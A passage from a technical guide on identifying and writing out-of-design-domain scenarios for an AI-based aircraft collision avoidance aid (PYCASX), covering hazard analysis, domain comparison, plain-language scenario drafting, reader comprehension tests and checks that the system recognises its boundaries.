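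The constituent design domain often contains assumptions that cannot be found by negating the operational domain. To find them, the writer compares the two tables and marks each row where the constituent design domain is narrower or introduces something new. Rows where it is wider usually matter less. Kaakai and colleagues note that developers may deliberately give a learned component a larger domain than the system's to make it more robust.

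Three of the 16 rows in the table for VCAS stand out: the reaction time of 0 seconds and the GPS error of zero for each of the two aircraft. HCAS has the same three rows. None of them appears in the operational domain table, so someone who read only that table would assume that PYCASX tolerates ordinary pilots and ordinary GPS receivers. The reaction time is even harder to defend because, under the ConOps, pilots must judge whether a manoeuvre is safe before they fly it, which nobody can do in 0 seconds.

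Established practice allows more time. The logic of TCAS includes a response delay of five seconds, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) expects pilots to respond to a first advisory within five seconds and to any later one within 2.5, as *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* reports. Remote pilots, whom PYCASX's operational domain expressly includes, may need longer because the advice and the response have to travel over a data link. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) models a quick remote response as four seconds and a slow one, perhaps with a call to a controller, as 12. The height that a pilot loses at 2,000 feet per minute follows directly:

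| Assumption | Delay | Height lost |
|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 0 s | 0 ft |
| ICAO, later advisories | 2.5 s | 83 ft |
| Remote pilot, quick | 4 s | 133 ft |
| TCAS, and ICAO for a first advisory | 5 s | 167 ft |
| Remote pilot, slow | 12 s | 400 ft |

Advisories from TCAS and ACAS X typically come 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). A five-second reaction therefore uses between an eighth and a quarter of the available time.

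A late pilot response can create dangers besides lost height. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) calculated which situations two aircraft could reach if the pilot responded three seconds late. Many near mid-air collisions became possible because the network kept reversing its advice. For example, the network may advise a descent because the intruder is just above, while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. Once the aircraft has passed above the intruder, the network may switch to advising a climb. Adding a penalty that prevented repeated reversals eliminated the near-collisions. The calculation doesn't estimate how often such events would happen, and PYCASX would need its own analysis. But the result is a good reason to treat the delay as a separate condition instead of simply subtracting 167 feet.

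A comparison can also show that a suspected condition doesn't need a scenario. PYCASX requires an aircraft that can accelerate vertically at one-third of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The US Federal Aviation Administration assumes only that pilots use at least one-quarter of g, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). An aircraft in level flight reaches a climb rate of 2,000 feet per minute in about three seconds at one-third of g, and in about four seconds at one-quarter. The gentler manoeuvre puts the aircraft only about 17 feet lower, so a scenario writer can reasonably omit this condition.

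If another team has defined a domain for the same task, the comparison can include it as well. Werner and colleagues compare their 18-row domain for HCAS with a description by the research consortium MLEAP that has only six parameters. The MLEAP description does not restrict the type of intruder, so a helicopter would not fall outside it. It also starts at a distance of 499 feet, whereas theirs starts at zero. Someone should therefore check whether HCAS gives sound advice about an intruder 300 feet away.

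### How the system gets outside, and what it meets there

The same condition can arise suddenly or slowly, and with or without anyone noticing. The six ways of operating outside the domain that Hawkins and colleagues list help to separate these cases. Each has a counterpart in PYCASX:

| Way of operating outside the domain | Example with PYCASX |
|---|---|
| The environment changes without warning | An intruder's transmitter fails during the encounter |
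| The system does not recognise the boundary | An intruder that never had a transmitter approaches, and the display stays blank |
| The boundary is vague or has moved | The weather worsens, but nobody can say when it has become "adverse" |
| The system recognises the boundary too late | A GPS warning appears 40 seconds into a 60-second encounter |
| Nobody can take over, so carrying on is the safest choice | GPS becomes unreliable in thick cloud where the controller has no radar picture, and the crew keep using the advice with caution |
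| Leaving the normal mode takes too long | The aircraft descends through 10,000 feet in the middle of a manoeuvre that the crew cannot safely break off |

The writer can combine each condition found so far with each row of this table and check whether the result makes sense. Most combinations will add nothing, but a useful one may change the scenario completely. For example, a crew who know that GPS has failed have different choices from a crew who do not.

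Next, the team describes the environment that the system enters. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a table comparing the main features inside and outside the domain. People who know the environment should take part, which for PYCASX means pilots and air traffic controllers. They should also consider whether the existing sensors still provide enough information to understand the situation.

An out-of-design condition often differs little from the design conditions. When an intruder has no ADS-B, the airspace, the weather and the pilot's own aircraft stay the same, and only the information about the intruder is missing. Bad weather changes far more. The crew lose the view from the window, and aircraft avoiding the same storm may crowd into a narrow corridor, where traffic density could also exceed its limit. Listing the differences before writing the scenario helps identify such linked conditions.

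### Analysing the hazards

In a HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, the team looks for possible deviations by applying a fixed set of guidewords to one element of the design at a time. Hawkins and colleagues explain how to interpret the guidewords for autonomous systems, and propose "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" as additions. Applied to the picture of the traffic that PYCASX builds from ADS-B, some of them give the following deviations:

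| Guideword | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| More | One aircraft appears as two |
| Less | An aircraft without a transmitter does not appear |
| Part of | A position arrives without an altitude |
| Other than | A helicopter appears as an aeroplane |
| Intermittent | An aircraft repeatedly vanishes and returns |
| Erroneous but credible | An altitude is wrong by a few hundred feet |

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how people and machines control one another. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could cause them, and the part of the world they can influence. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands in one direction and feedback in the other. For each command, they ask when giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time would be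 dangerous. Finally, they look for what could cause each dangerous case, such as missing feedback or a mistaken belief about the situation.

For PYCASX, the loss is people's lives and the hazard is two aircraft too close together. The pilots control the aircraft, and both PYCASX and the air traffic controller influence the pilots. For example, it is dangerous if the crew do not turn or climb while an intruder without a transmitter converges. They might fail to act because they mistakenly believe that a blank display means no other aircraft are nearby.

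The same diagram shows that a pilot can receive opposing instructions from the equipment and the controller. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, one crew followed their TCAS advisory to descend. The other crew had an advisory to climb but descended on the controller's instruction, and the aircraft collided. A HAZOP of the traffic data alone would probably miss this kind of conflict, because the problem was which instruction the pilots should follow.

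HAZOP therefore suits the data that enter a learned component, and STPA suits the people around it. A team with time for only one should probably choose STPA for an advisory system like PYCASX, where a person decides on every manoeuvre. Evidence that STPA works for AI is encouraging but limited. Rismani and colleagues applied it to a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automated insulin system and text-to-image tools. They concluded that its four steps can be used for AI with adaptations, but they relied on their own experience as analysts and did not directly compare STPA with HAZOP.

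Hawkins and colleagues record a hazardous scenario in a standard form that combines the task, the state of the environment and the decision. An entry for PYCASX could read, "The aircraft is in cruise, an intruder without a transmitter is converging, and the crew hold their course." Whoever writes the full scenario can start from such an entry and still choose the wording.

### Checking the list against data

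Field data can reveal conditions that nobody anticipated when defining the scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking the defined scenarios against data from systems in operation, to see whether they cover every situation that has occurred. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off component whose domain ends at Mach 0.4, although heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that speed. If such aircraft use the component, operation will expose a missing requirement, and the developers must then extend the domain or restrict the component to other aircraft.

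Data can also show which parts of a specified domain do not occur in practice. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the domains of VCAS and HCAS from recorded states. Christensen also co-authored the PYCASX framework. The method centers a bell-shaped function on each recorded state and combines the functions into a single score between 0 and 1. A new situation counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold.

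The team used 622,110 recorded states for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS. They set the threshold so that it should wrongly exclude about 10 percent of situations like those recorded. With this threshold, the method recognised only 59 percent of the test situations inside the known VCAS domain and 46 percent of those inside the HCAS domain, mainly because the recorded states did not cover large parts of either domain. The system is allowed to operate in those parts, but the records contain no examples from them, so they belong among the candidate conditions.

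The researchers also tested how different methods handle a hole in a domain by removing a region from the VCAS data and checking whether each method still treated it as part of the domain. A convex hull, the shape formed by stretching a skin around all the remaining points, wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of test points from the removed region. The new method accepted 4.2 percent, and 0.55 percent once the researchers had marked the region as forbidden. A simple boundary can therefore include combinations that are outside the design conditions and that a scenario writer needs to find.

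Neither kind of check proves that a condition is safe. Christensen and colleagues emphasise that their method shows where data are dense, so a dangerous situation that appears often in the records falls inside the domain. The data source also limits what the checks can find. A recording of ADS-B messages, however long, omits aircraft without ADS-B. To learn how often PYCASX would miss an intruder, the team needs radar data or reports from pilots.

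### Ranking and selecting

The search produces too many candidate conditions to describe them all. For PYCASX, five make a reasonable shortlist. The ratings below are illustrative judgements, which a real team would have to replace with evidence.

| Condition | Source | Likelihood | Severity | What a scenario would teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder without ADS-B | Negated row | Depends on the airspace | Possible collision | A blank display does not mean an empty sky |
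| Adverse weather | Excluded row | Frequent | Higher if the crew still rely on the aid | When to switch off, and how to keep a lookout without a view |
| More than 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile | Negated row | Occasional | Several conflicts at once | Avoiding one intruder may lead towards another |
| Pilot reacts after five seconds | Comparison of domains | Almost every advisory | About 167 feet of height lost, possible reversals | Advice has to arrive earlier |
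| Wrong GPS position | Comparison of domains | Rare from solar storms, more likely with jamming | Possible collision | Normal-looking advice can be wrong |

Analysts often rank hazards by multiplying probability by severity. Khlaaf (2023) adopts this method for AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, but acknowledges that finding the probabilities remains an open problem. The product can also give a rare disaster the same rank as a frequent nuisance. It is safer to keep the two ratings separate and to retain any condition that could plausibly end in a collision, even if nobody can estimate its probability.

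The last column matters most when several candidates have similar risks. Whether an intruder never had a transmitter or its transmitter failed before the encounter, the crew see the same blank display and must respond in the same way, so one scenario is enough. Wrong GPS data need a separate scenario because the display then shows information that the crew have to doubt. The developers should correct the assumption behind the five-second reaction, but until they do, a scenario can explain why the advice may come too late.

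Combinations need stricter selection, because the 29 single departures form 406 pairs (29 × 28 ÷ 2). Software testers often aim for pairwise coverage, in which every combination of values for any two parameters occurs in at least one test. For 29 conditions that each either hold or fail, a known result in combinatorics gives a minimum of eight tests. But about half of the conditions fail at once in the average test, and some combinations will be physically impossible. A computer can run the possible ones, but a pilot who read about a flight with 14 simultaneous departures would learn nothing about any of them.

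Pairwise coverage is therefore a sensible target for a simulator campaign, but readers of a ConOps need only the pairs in which one condition removes the fallback for the other. The five shortlisted conditions form ten pairs. The most important is an intruder without ADS-B in adverse weather, because cloud blocks the view the crew would otherwise rely on. A manageable set for PYCASX would be five scenarios with one condition each and a sixth with this pair.

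### Systems whose domain is hard to state

Design conditions are easier to define for altitude and speed, which have units, than for a general-purpose language model, which accepts almost any text and which people use for tasks its developers never considered. Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, argues that such models still need an operational design domain, because without one they have too many possible uses for anyone to assess their risks. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

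Her proposed domain has five main categories: the field of application, the people involved, the interfaces and components through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the organisation's assets. Developers or users of a model would carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters from doctors' notes in English. Negating the domain for this use produces recognisable out-of-design conditions, such as notes in another language, a patient using the tool directly, or a doctor asking it to recommend a drug dose.

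The later steps are harder. Khlaaf's categories are headings without ranges of permitted values, and even a narrow use can have an unclear boundary. For example, writing a discharge letter normally includes copying doses from the notes but not suggesting new ones, yet a copied dose and a suggested one may look identical in the letter. Comparison with the constituent design domain may be impossible, because a hospital that buys access to a model will usually not know in detail what data the supplier trained it on.

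Ranking is also uncertain. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a biased language model has an "occasional" likelihood, which covers anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. This hundredfold range is too wide to separate most candidates. Rismani and colleagues add that people often disagree about what counts as harm from an AI system, whereas everyone agrees that a crashing aircraft is unsafe. They also consider hazards harder to identify in generative models, because of their complex outputs, than in a simple linear model.

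These doubts are a stronger objection to defining a domain for the model than to defining one for a specific application. The hospital can define its own task, users and language, and it can choose scenarios by severity when it has no reliable probabilities. The request for a drug dose would be a good first scenario, because a wrong answer could seriously harm a patient and the doctor might regard the question as part of writing the letter.

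## Writing the scenario for readers without technical training

The search for conditions produces short entries such as "intruder without ADS-B". An engineer can work from this entry, but a pilot cannot tell from it what to do, and a passenger may not understand it. The writer has to turn it into an account that people in different jobs can follow, while keeping the exact values that engineers need for testing.

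### Who reads the text, and what they have to decide

In objective CO-01, EASA asks applicants to record the role, responsibilities and expected expertise of everyone who will use the system. This record is easy to leave incomplete. In his master's thesis, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, which preceded the article on PYCASX, Werner (2025) concedes that his ConOps only partly identifies the end users and their goals, because it does not state what each of them knows or wants to achieve.

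Some people who need to read the scenario never operate the system. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Habli, Preston and Sujan, 2025) analyses 22 demonstrator projects and criticises the narrow, technology-driven view that safety assurance often takes. An autonomous ship, for example, depends on port, docking and maintenance services, and its interactions with them can create hazards. In the PYCASX encounter, the air traffic controller may be the only person who knows about the aircraft without a transmitter. The fallback depends on the controller, so controllers need to read the scenario as well as pilots.

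The writer can judge how much detail readers need by asking what they must be able to decide afterwards:

| Reader | Decision after reading |
|---|---|
| Pilot | Whether a blank display is a reason to stop looking, and when to ask the controller for help |
| Air traffic controller | Whether to warn a crew about an aircraft that their equipment may not show |
| Nurse with an automated infusion pump | When to stop relying on the pump, and what to do for the patient first |
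| Airline or hospital manager | Where to allow the system, and how many trained people must be present |
| Regulator | Whether the stated limits and the fallback are complete enough for approval |
| Affected public | Whether to accept the risk, or how to reduce it |

For PYCASX, the affected public includes the owners of light aircraft without transmitters, who might decide to buy one after reading the scenario.

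All these people should read the same text. If managers get a summary in which "the crew resolve the conflict" while pilots get the individual steps, the managers may underestimate how much the fallback demands of the crew. Detail that only some readers need can go into an annex. An example is Werner's finding that the VCAS network alone guarantees the correct advice in 94.9 percent of cases and the HCAS network in 97.9 percent, which regulators need to understand why PYCASX adds lookup tables but pilots don't need.

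### A template for out-of-design scenarios

Werner and colleagues want the steps of a scenario to state the environmental conditions, the functions of the system and the division of tasks between system and user. The thesis also has the writer describe the context first, then the event that triggers the action, then what the system and the people do.

Werner follows this order in three scenarios for PYCASX. In two of them the equipment gives advice, the pilots carry it out for 10 or 20 seconds, and the danger passes. The third, which he labels "degraded", takes place on a flight from Munich to Berlin. Two intruders turn onto a collision course at once, and PYCASX calculates a descent to avoid one and a climb to avoid the other. It cannot choose between the two manoeuvres, so it announces the problem, displays both aircraft and leaves the decision to the pilots.

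The degraded scenario describes a real limit of the system. But both intruders broadcast their positions, and nothing in the story violates the operational domain. To describe a flight outside the domain, the writer has to answer some further questions:

| Part | What the text should state |
|---|---|
| What has changed | The condition that no longer holds, and its cause |
| What the system still does | The functions that continue to work normally |
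| What the system shows or announces | The exact display, sound or silence that the user notices |
| What each person must do, and by when | The action, the person responsible and a deadline that this person can observe |
| What people can no longer rely on | Every output that the condition makes doubtful or useless |
| How it ends | The event after which normal use may resume, and who confirms it |

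Writers tend to forget to say what still works in the scenario. When an aircraft without a transmitter approaches, PYCASX still tracks every aircraft that broadcasts. A crew who read only that the system "does not work" in this situation might switch it off and lose protection against those aircraft too.

The deadline also needs to be in units the pilots can track. Engineers count the seconds before the closest approach, but nobody in the cockpit can see that count. The pilots do hear the controller report the distance to the other aircraft, so they can meet a deadline given in miles.

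### One encounter, written twice

Neither the thesis nor the later article contains an encounter with an intruder that lacks ADS-B. The following example is therefore illustrative, with invented speeds, distances and radio calls. An engineer might write it like this:

> The own aircraft is an aeroplane flying level at 12,000 ft and 300 kn, with valid GPS and PYCASX on. The intruder is an aeroplane flying level at 12,000 ft and 180 kn on the opposite track, with its communication type set to "none". They are in class C airspace with no adverse weather. The aircraft are 8 NM apart at t = 0, and if neither manoeuvres, they reach their closest approach at t = 60 s with a miss distance of 0. No track or advisory is expected for this intruder.

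The entry "communication type = none" shows an engineer which row of the operational domain no longer holds and which functions fail. Werner divides the work of PYCASX into numbered functions. F1.1 detects other aircraft, and F1.2 determines their position, height and speed. Neither function works for this intruder without a broadcast, so the later functions, which calculate the closest approach and select the advice, receive no data about it.

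For everyone else, the same encounter could read as follows:

1. A regional airliner is cruising at 12,000 feet in clear air. It carries PYCASX, an aid that warns the pilots if another aircraft comes dangerously close. One pilot is flying and the other is handling the radio.
2. A light aircraft that does not broadcast its position is flying straight towards the airliner at the same altitude.
3. PYCASX still tracks all aircraft that broadcast, but it receives nothing from this one. The display stays blank and the loudspeaker stays silent, just as they would if the sky were empty.
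4. The air traffic controller sees the light aircraft on radar. She tells the crew by radio that it is straight ahead, eight miles away and at their altitude. The two aircraft will meet in about a minute.
5. The pilots act on the controller's warning and ignore the blank display. They look for the light aircraft through the window.
6. If neither pilot has seen it by the time the controller reports it six miles away, the pilot on the radio must ask for a new altitude at once.
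7. Neither pilot sees it, so they ask. The controller tells them to descend to 11,000 feet. The flying pilot must begin the descent before the aircraft are less than four miles apart.
8. The light aircraft passes about 700 feet above the airliner. The controller confirms that it is behind them and later clears the crew to return to 12,000 feet.
9. The crew leave PYCASX on, because it still protects them against aircraft that broadcast. It cannot warn them about any that do not, so they keep looking out for the rest of the flight. If the controller had not seen the light aircraft, only the pilots' own eyes could have prevented a collision.

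The four-mile deadline gives the crew time to meet the example's target of passing at least 500 feet below the other aircraft. The two aircraft approach each other at 480 knots, or one nautical mile every 7.5 seconds, so they cover four miles in 30 seconds. In that time, an airliner descending at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, would drop 750 feet. It takes a moment to reach that rate, which reduces the descent by about 40 feet, to about 700. If the crew began at two miles, they would pass only about 335 feet below the other aircraft.

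Step 9 contains the most important limitation. Without it, readers could conclude that a controller will always notice the aircraft that PYCASX misses. A writer may be tempted to leave it out because the story has already ended well by that point.

### How a plain sentence keeps its numbers

Engineers of automated cars have faced the same conflict between readable and exact scenarios. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, found that the stages of development make contradictory demands. Experts who discuss hazards need ordinary language, while test software needs a compact format with exact values, which people can hardly read. They proposed three levels of detail:

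- A functional scenario describes the situation in words, for example a car that follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway in a curve.
- A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and a range for each, such as the speeds of the car and the truck. It can also state how likely the values are.
- A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, so that a test team can repeat it exactly.

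The nine plain steps are a functional scenario, and the engineer's statement is a concrete one. The logical scenario connects them. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) calls the step from words to ranges "formalization" and uses the design conditions as the input to it. For an out-of-design scenario, the writer changes this method slightly by setting one parameter outside the operational domain and keeping the others inside, so that the cause of any test failure is easier to find.

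| Plain text | Parameter | Range | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "does not broadcast its position" | Intruder's communication type | None (outside the domain) | None |
| "is cruising" | Own airspeed | 250 to 350 kn | 300 kn |
| "a light aircraft" | Intruder's airspeed | 100 to 200 kn | 180 kn |
| "at the same altitude" | Intruder's altitude minus own | −100 to +100 ft | 0 ft |
| "eight miles away" | Distance at the first radio call | 8 NM | 8 NM |
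| "before the aircraft are less than four miles apart" | Distance at the start of the descent | 4 to 5 NM | 4 NM |

The writer can use this table to check whether the plain sentences hold for the whole range. "About a minute" is acceptable, since eight miles take between 52 and 82 seconds at these speeds. "About 700 feet" is too high when both aircraft fly at the top of their ranges, because the crew then have only 26 seconds after the four-mile mark and descend about 615 feet. If the light aircraft was also 100 feet lower than the airliner, the gap shrinks to about 515 feet. A scenario meant to cover the whole range should therefore read "at least 500 feet above", which is just as easy to understand.

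The table also defines words that readers might understand differently. To a pilot, a mile is a nautical mile, but a passenger may think of the shorter statute mile. Menzel and colleagues recommend a fixed vocabulary with distinct terms, because experts from different fields describe the same thing at different levels of detail. In the plain steps, the other aircraft is always "the light aircraft". If the writer called it "the traffic" in one step and "the intruder" in the next, some readers would think there was a third aircraft.

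Software can do part of the translation if the scenario uses a restricted vocabulary. *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (2019) describes an automated method for converting keyword descriptions of German motorway traffic into parameters and then into simulator files. A person still has to fill in the table from ordinary prose like the nine steps.

One logical scenario can produce a large number of tests, but pilots still need to read only one text. According to *SceML* (2021), the number of tests depends on how many variables there are, how wide their ranges are and how finely the team divides them. Four of the rows above have a range of numbers, and taking five values from each yields 625 concrete scenarios (5 × 5 × 5 × 5).

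The translation also works in reverse. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers can find concrete scenarios in recorded data and assign each to a logical scenario whose ranges it fits. If a crew later reports meeting an aircraft without a transmitter at a closing speed of 420 knots, the existing text probably covers it. An encounter at 900 knots would need a new scenario, because the aircraft would close a four-mile gap in only 16 seconds.

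A list of separate ranges can lose information that the plain sentences contain, such as the fact in step 7 that the descent follows the controller's instruction. If the team widened the ranges for the radio call and the start of the descent until they overlapped, a computer could generate a flight in which the crew begin the descent before the call. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) explains that the original definition of a logical scenario allows for such relations between parameters, but that the standard language OpenSCENARIO XML does not include them because practitioners had not taken up the idea. The paper also describes a further level, the abstract scenario, in which engineers write rules such as "the descent begins after the instruction". For a scenario with few dependencies, a sentence below the table describing them is enough.

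Neurohr and colleagues also found that people had used the original definitions inconsistently. It was unclear, for example, whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting point or everything that happens afterwards. In their stricter definition it assigns a scene to every moment. In the PYCASX example, the distance d in nautical miles and the height difference h in feet would be

d(t) = 8 − t / 7.5

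h(t) = 0 until t = 30, then 25 × (t − 30)

where t is the time in seconds since the first radio call and the formula for h ignores the few seconds in which the airliner settles into its descent. Before a test with real pilots, the team can fix only the starting scene and the behaviour of the light aircraft. They learn the rest of h(t) from the recording, because it depends on what the crew do. A scenario text should therefore make clear which steps are instructions and which are predictions. In step 7, "must begin the descent" is an instruction, while "neither pilot sees it" is an assumption about one particular flight.

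### Faults that hide the limit

Technical terms often obscure a system's limits. The operational domain of PYCASX excludes "adverse conditions", which a pilot might take to mean any thunderstorm or poor visibility. Werner means only conditions that would keep the aircraft from performing as assumed in the system's design. As a last resort, PYCASX should work in all other weather. A plain version could read, "Do not rely on PYCASX if ice or strong winds could prevent the aircraft from climbing or descending at 2,000 feet per minute." This also replaces a vague label with a value from the domain table.

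Abbreviations can also hide contradictions. In the list of PYCASX's advisories, "SCL 2500" stands for a strengthened climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more. Writing it out as "the pilot must now climb at 2,500 feet per minute" prompts readers to ask whether the aircraft can climb that fast. The operational domain requires a climb rate of only 2,000 feet per minute, so an aircraft could satisfy every row of the table and still be unable to follow the advice. The developers should either raise the required climb rate or explain what a crew should do when the aircraft cannot climb as fast as advised.

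Another common fault is to name a fallback without describing it. In the degraded scenario with two intruders, Werner writes that "the pilots chose an adequate action to prevent the collision". The equipment can no longer help at this point, yet the reader doesn't learn what the pilots should do. A usable version would state what the pilots compare on the display, which manoeuvres remain when avoiding one intruder requires a climb and avoiding the other requires a descent, who decides, and how long they have. If the developers cannot supply these details, the design has a gap as well as the text.

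Writers also tend to assume that the person who takes over is ready. The PYCASX ConOps gives pilots five seconds to carry out an advisory, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A scenario misleads its readers if it states this rule but then gives the result that VCAS calculates for an instant reaction. Tests have to establish how fast people really take over, but the text must at least use the same figure as the design.

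In a hospital scenario, "The nurse takes over the infusion" presupposes a nurse who is at the bed, knows the current dose and has both hands free. A better version would be: "The pump sounds an alarm. The nurse may be with another patient and could take two minutes to arrive. Until then, the pump continues at the last dose a doctor approved." The two minutes and the pump's behaviour are invented, but the real text needs a figure and a rule like these. A doctor who reads the rule can object that the last approved dose may be wrong for a patient who is getting worse.

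### Review by people who do the work

Scenario writers usually know how people are supposed to work, which may differ from how they actually work. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, practical guidance on AI in healthcare, calls these "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done" and bases operating scenarios on work-as-done. In its example, an infusion pump needs a nurse when a patient unexpectedly gets worse. The guidance recommends finding out what the system and its users each have to do and in what order, what information they need, how they communicate, and what else the users may be doing at the same time.

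A review of the PYCASX text with pilots and controllers could use the same questions. A pilot may object that a light aircraft seen head-on is only a dot at six miles, so waiting to see it wastes time. If both pilots look out of the window, nobody is watching the instruments. Another crew may be using the radio frequency when the pilot wants to ask for a new altitude. At a closing speed of 480 knots, the distance between the aircraft shrinks from six miles to four in 15 seconds, and the pilot has to make the request, get an answer and start the descent in that time. A controller might add that she would order the descent in her first call. In that case the writer should change steps 4 to 7, because pilots would otherwise learn from the published text to wait.

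The York guidance mentions two techniques that can make such a review more systematic. In a hierarchical task analysis, the team breaks a goal into smaller ones and writes a plan for their order, which can include a loop. The crew's plan would be to keep looking out and listening to the reported distances until a pilot sees the aircraft or the controller reports six miles, and then avoid it or ask for a new altitude. In a functional resonance analysis, the team studies how ordinary variations in several activities combine. A slightly late call, a busy frequency and a slow reply are all normal, but together they could delay the descent until the aircraft are three miles apart, which would reduce the gap from about 700 feet to about 520.

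*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) takes a similar approach to aviation. It first describes the people, equipment and assumptions, then collects conditions that vary. These include system failures and extreme weather, but also typical reaction times, normal transmission delays and differences in how people interpret information. It then attaches these conditions to critical scenarios, such as two aircraft converging on one route. This approach makes reviewers' comments easier for a writer to handle, since most of them can be attached to a particular step. The paper also recommends involving the regulator well before a system is ready for approval, when changes are still cheap.

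A simulation replay helps reviewers who find it hard to imagine the encounter from a text. Because PYCASX runs with FlightGear, a team could record the nine steps from the pilots' seats and stop the replay at each decision. The team should also record a flight in which the display is blank because the sky is empty. The two recordings look the same at step 3, and a reviewer who thinks they can tell them apart at that point has misunderstood the limit. Reviewers watching a replay expect a dangerous encounter, so their alertness is a poor guide to that of a crew three hours into a quiet flight.

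### Checking that readers have understood

Reviewers may approve a text because it sounds reasonable, even if they have misread it. Werner's thesis checks the PYCASX ConOps only for its contents, using five requirements that concern the users, their goals, their tasks, the scenarios and the division of work. A ConOps could meet all five and still lead pilots to believe that a blank display means no other aircraft are nearby.

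There is some reason to expect such errors. Stroeve and colleagues cite an irony described by the researcher Endsley, that more intelligent AI systems are harder to understand, so people find it harder to recognise their limitations and judge when to use them. This is a general argument, so developers have to test their own readers to find out how often pilots would misread a particular display.

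A short set of questions is enough for a first check. Readers should answer in their own words after putting the text away:

| Question | Answer that shows understanding |
|---|---|
| The PYCASX display is blank. What do you know about nearby aircraft? | Nothing about those that do not broadcast |
| The controller reports an aircraft ahead, but PYCASX is silent. Which do you act on? | The controller's report |
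| You cannot see the aircraft. When must you ask for a new altitude? | At six miles at the latest |
| The aircraft has passed. What can PYCASX now warn you about? | The same as before: only aircraft that broadcast |
| An aircraft disappears from the display. Has it gone? | Not necessarily; its transmitter may have failed |

The last question is about a situation that is not in the scenario, so readers can work out the answer if they have understood why the display was blank, but will probably get it wrong if they have only memorised the steps. The questions should suit the decisions the reader makes, so a manager might instead have to say on which routes the airline should restrict the system.

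An average score is misleading here because a pilot who answers four of five questions correctly but trusts the blank display scores 80 percent despite missing the point of the scenario. The team should decide beforehand which wrong answers are dangerous, and assume that each one a reader gives is due to a fault in the text until they find another explanation.

A small group of readers will reveal common misunderstandings but not rare ones. If a share p of all readers would misread a sentence, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen readers does so is

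1 − (1 − p)^n

A test with five readers has an 83 percent chance of revealing a misunderstanding that affects 30 percent of people, but only a 41 percent chance of revealing one that affects 10 percent. The team would need 22 readers to raise that chance to 90 percent. Even if ten readers all answer correctly, up to about a quarter of all readers could still answer incorrectly, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

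The check can take place early because it needs only a text and some readers. Tests with representative users in the real operating environment belong to level 7 of the nine-level human readiness scale that Stroeve and colleagues use, and by then a display is expensive to change. If readers still misinterpret the blank display after two or three rewrites, the developers should change the display itself, for example by adding a permanent label that reads "Broadcasting aircraft only".

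## Checking whether the system recognises that it has left its design conditions

In the written encounter, the crew could start the fallback only because a controller saw the light aircraft on radar and told them. The chance that a fallback of this kind protects people is therefore a product:

P(protected) = P(recognised in time) × P(fallback works once it starts)

Suppose crews learn of only 60 percent of aircraft in time, and avoid 99 percent of those. The fallback then protects them in about 59 percent of encounters (0.60 × 0.99). A perfect fallback would raise this to 60 percent, whereas recognising 90 percent of the aircraft in time would raise it to about 89 percent. Protection that runs all the time, such as a lookout on every flight, does not depend on this recognition, but it takes attention even when no other aircraft are nearby.

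### Twelve checks at the boundary

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to examine boundary recognition in at least four cases: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering the domain. In each case, recognition can come too early or too late (timing), it can be mistaken or missing (accuracy), or the system can stay in one state too briefly or too long (hysteresis).

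Checking each of the four cases for each of the three faults gives twelve checks. The table applies them to PYCASX's minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. It assumes a monitor that shows the crew whether the aid is available and warns them before its availability changes.

| Case | Timing | Accuracy | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching from inside, in a descent | The warning comes at 10,050 feet, too late for the crew to prepare | No warning comes, because the altimeter reads too high | The warning vanishes although the descent continues |
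| Crossing | The status changes only at 9,500 feet | The status remains "available" throughout the flight below 10,000 feet | The status flickers while the aircraft flies level near 10,000 feet |
| Approaching from outside, in a climb | "Available soon" appears at 7,000 feet, and the crew relax their lookout | "Available soon" appears although the aircraft is levelling off at 9,000 feet | The message stays on after the aircraft has begun to descend again |
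| Re-entering | The aid comes on only at 12,000 feet | The aid comes on at 9,800 feet, because the altimeter reads too high | The aid comes on, drops out and comes on again in an uneven climb |

Only some of the twelve faults are dangerous. An aid that comes on late deprives the crew of some help, whereas one that comes on early may give them advice outside the domain. Developers have to mitigate only the faults that could cause harm, but they need to consider all twelve to identify them. The 29 single departures from PYCASX's table therefore require up to 348 checks (29 × 12). Some do not apply. For example, if a transmitter fails suddenly, there is no approach to the boundary to recognise.

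Hawkins and colleagues warn that tests can only sample a complex boundary, so developers may need simulation and analysis as well. They suggest that a system could prevent flickering by reporting itself outside the domain for a minimum period after each crossing. The length of that period needs its own justification, because too long a period is also a hysteresis fault.

### Proxies, margins and delay

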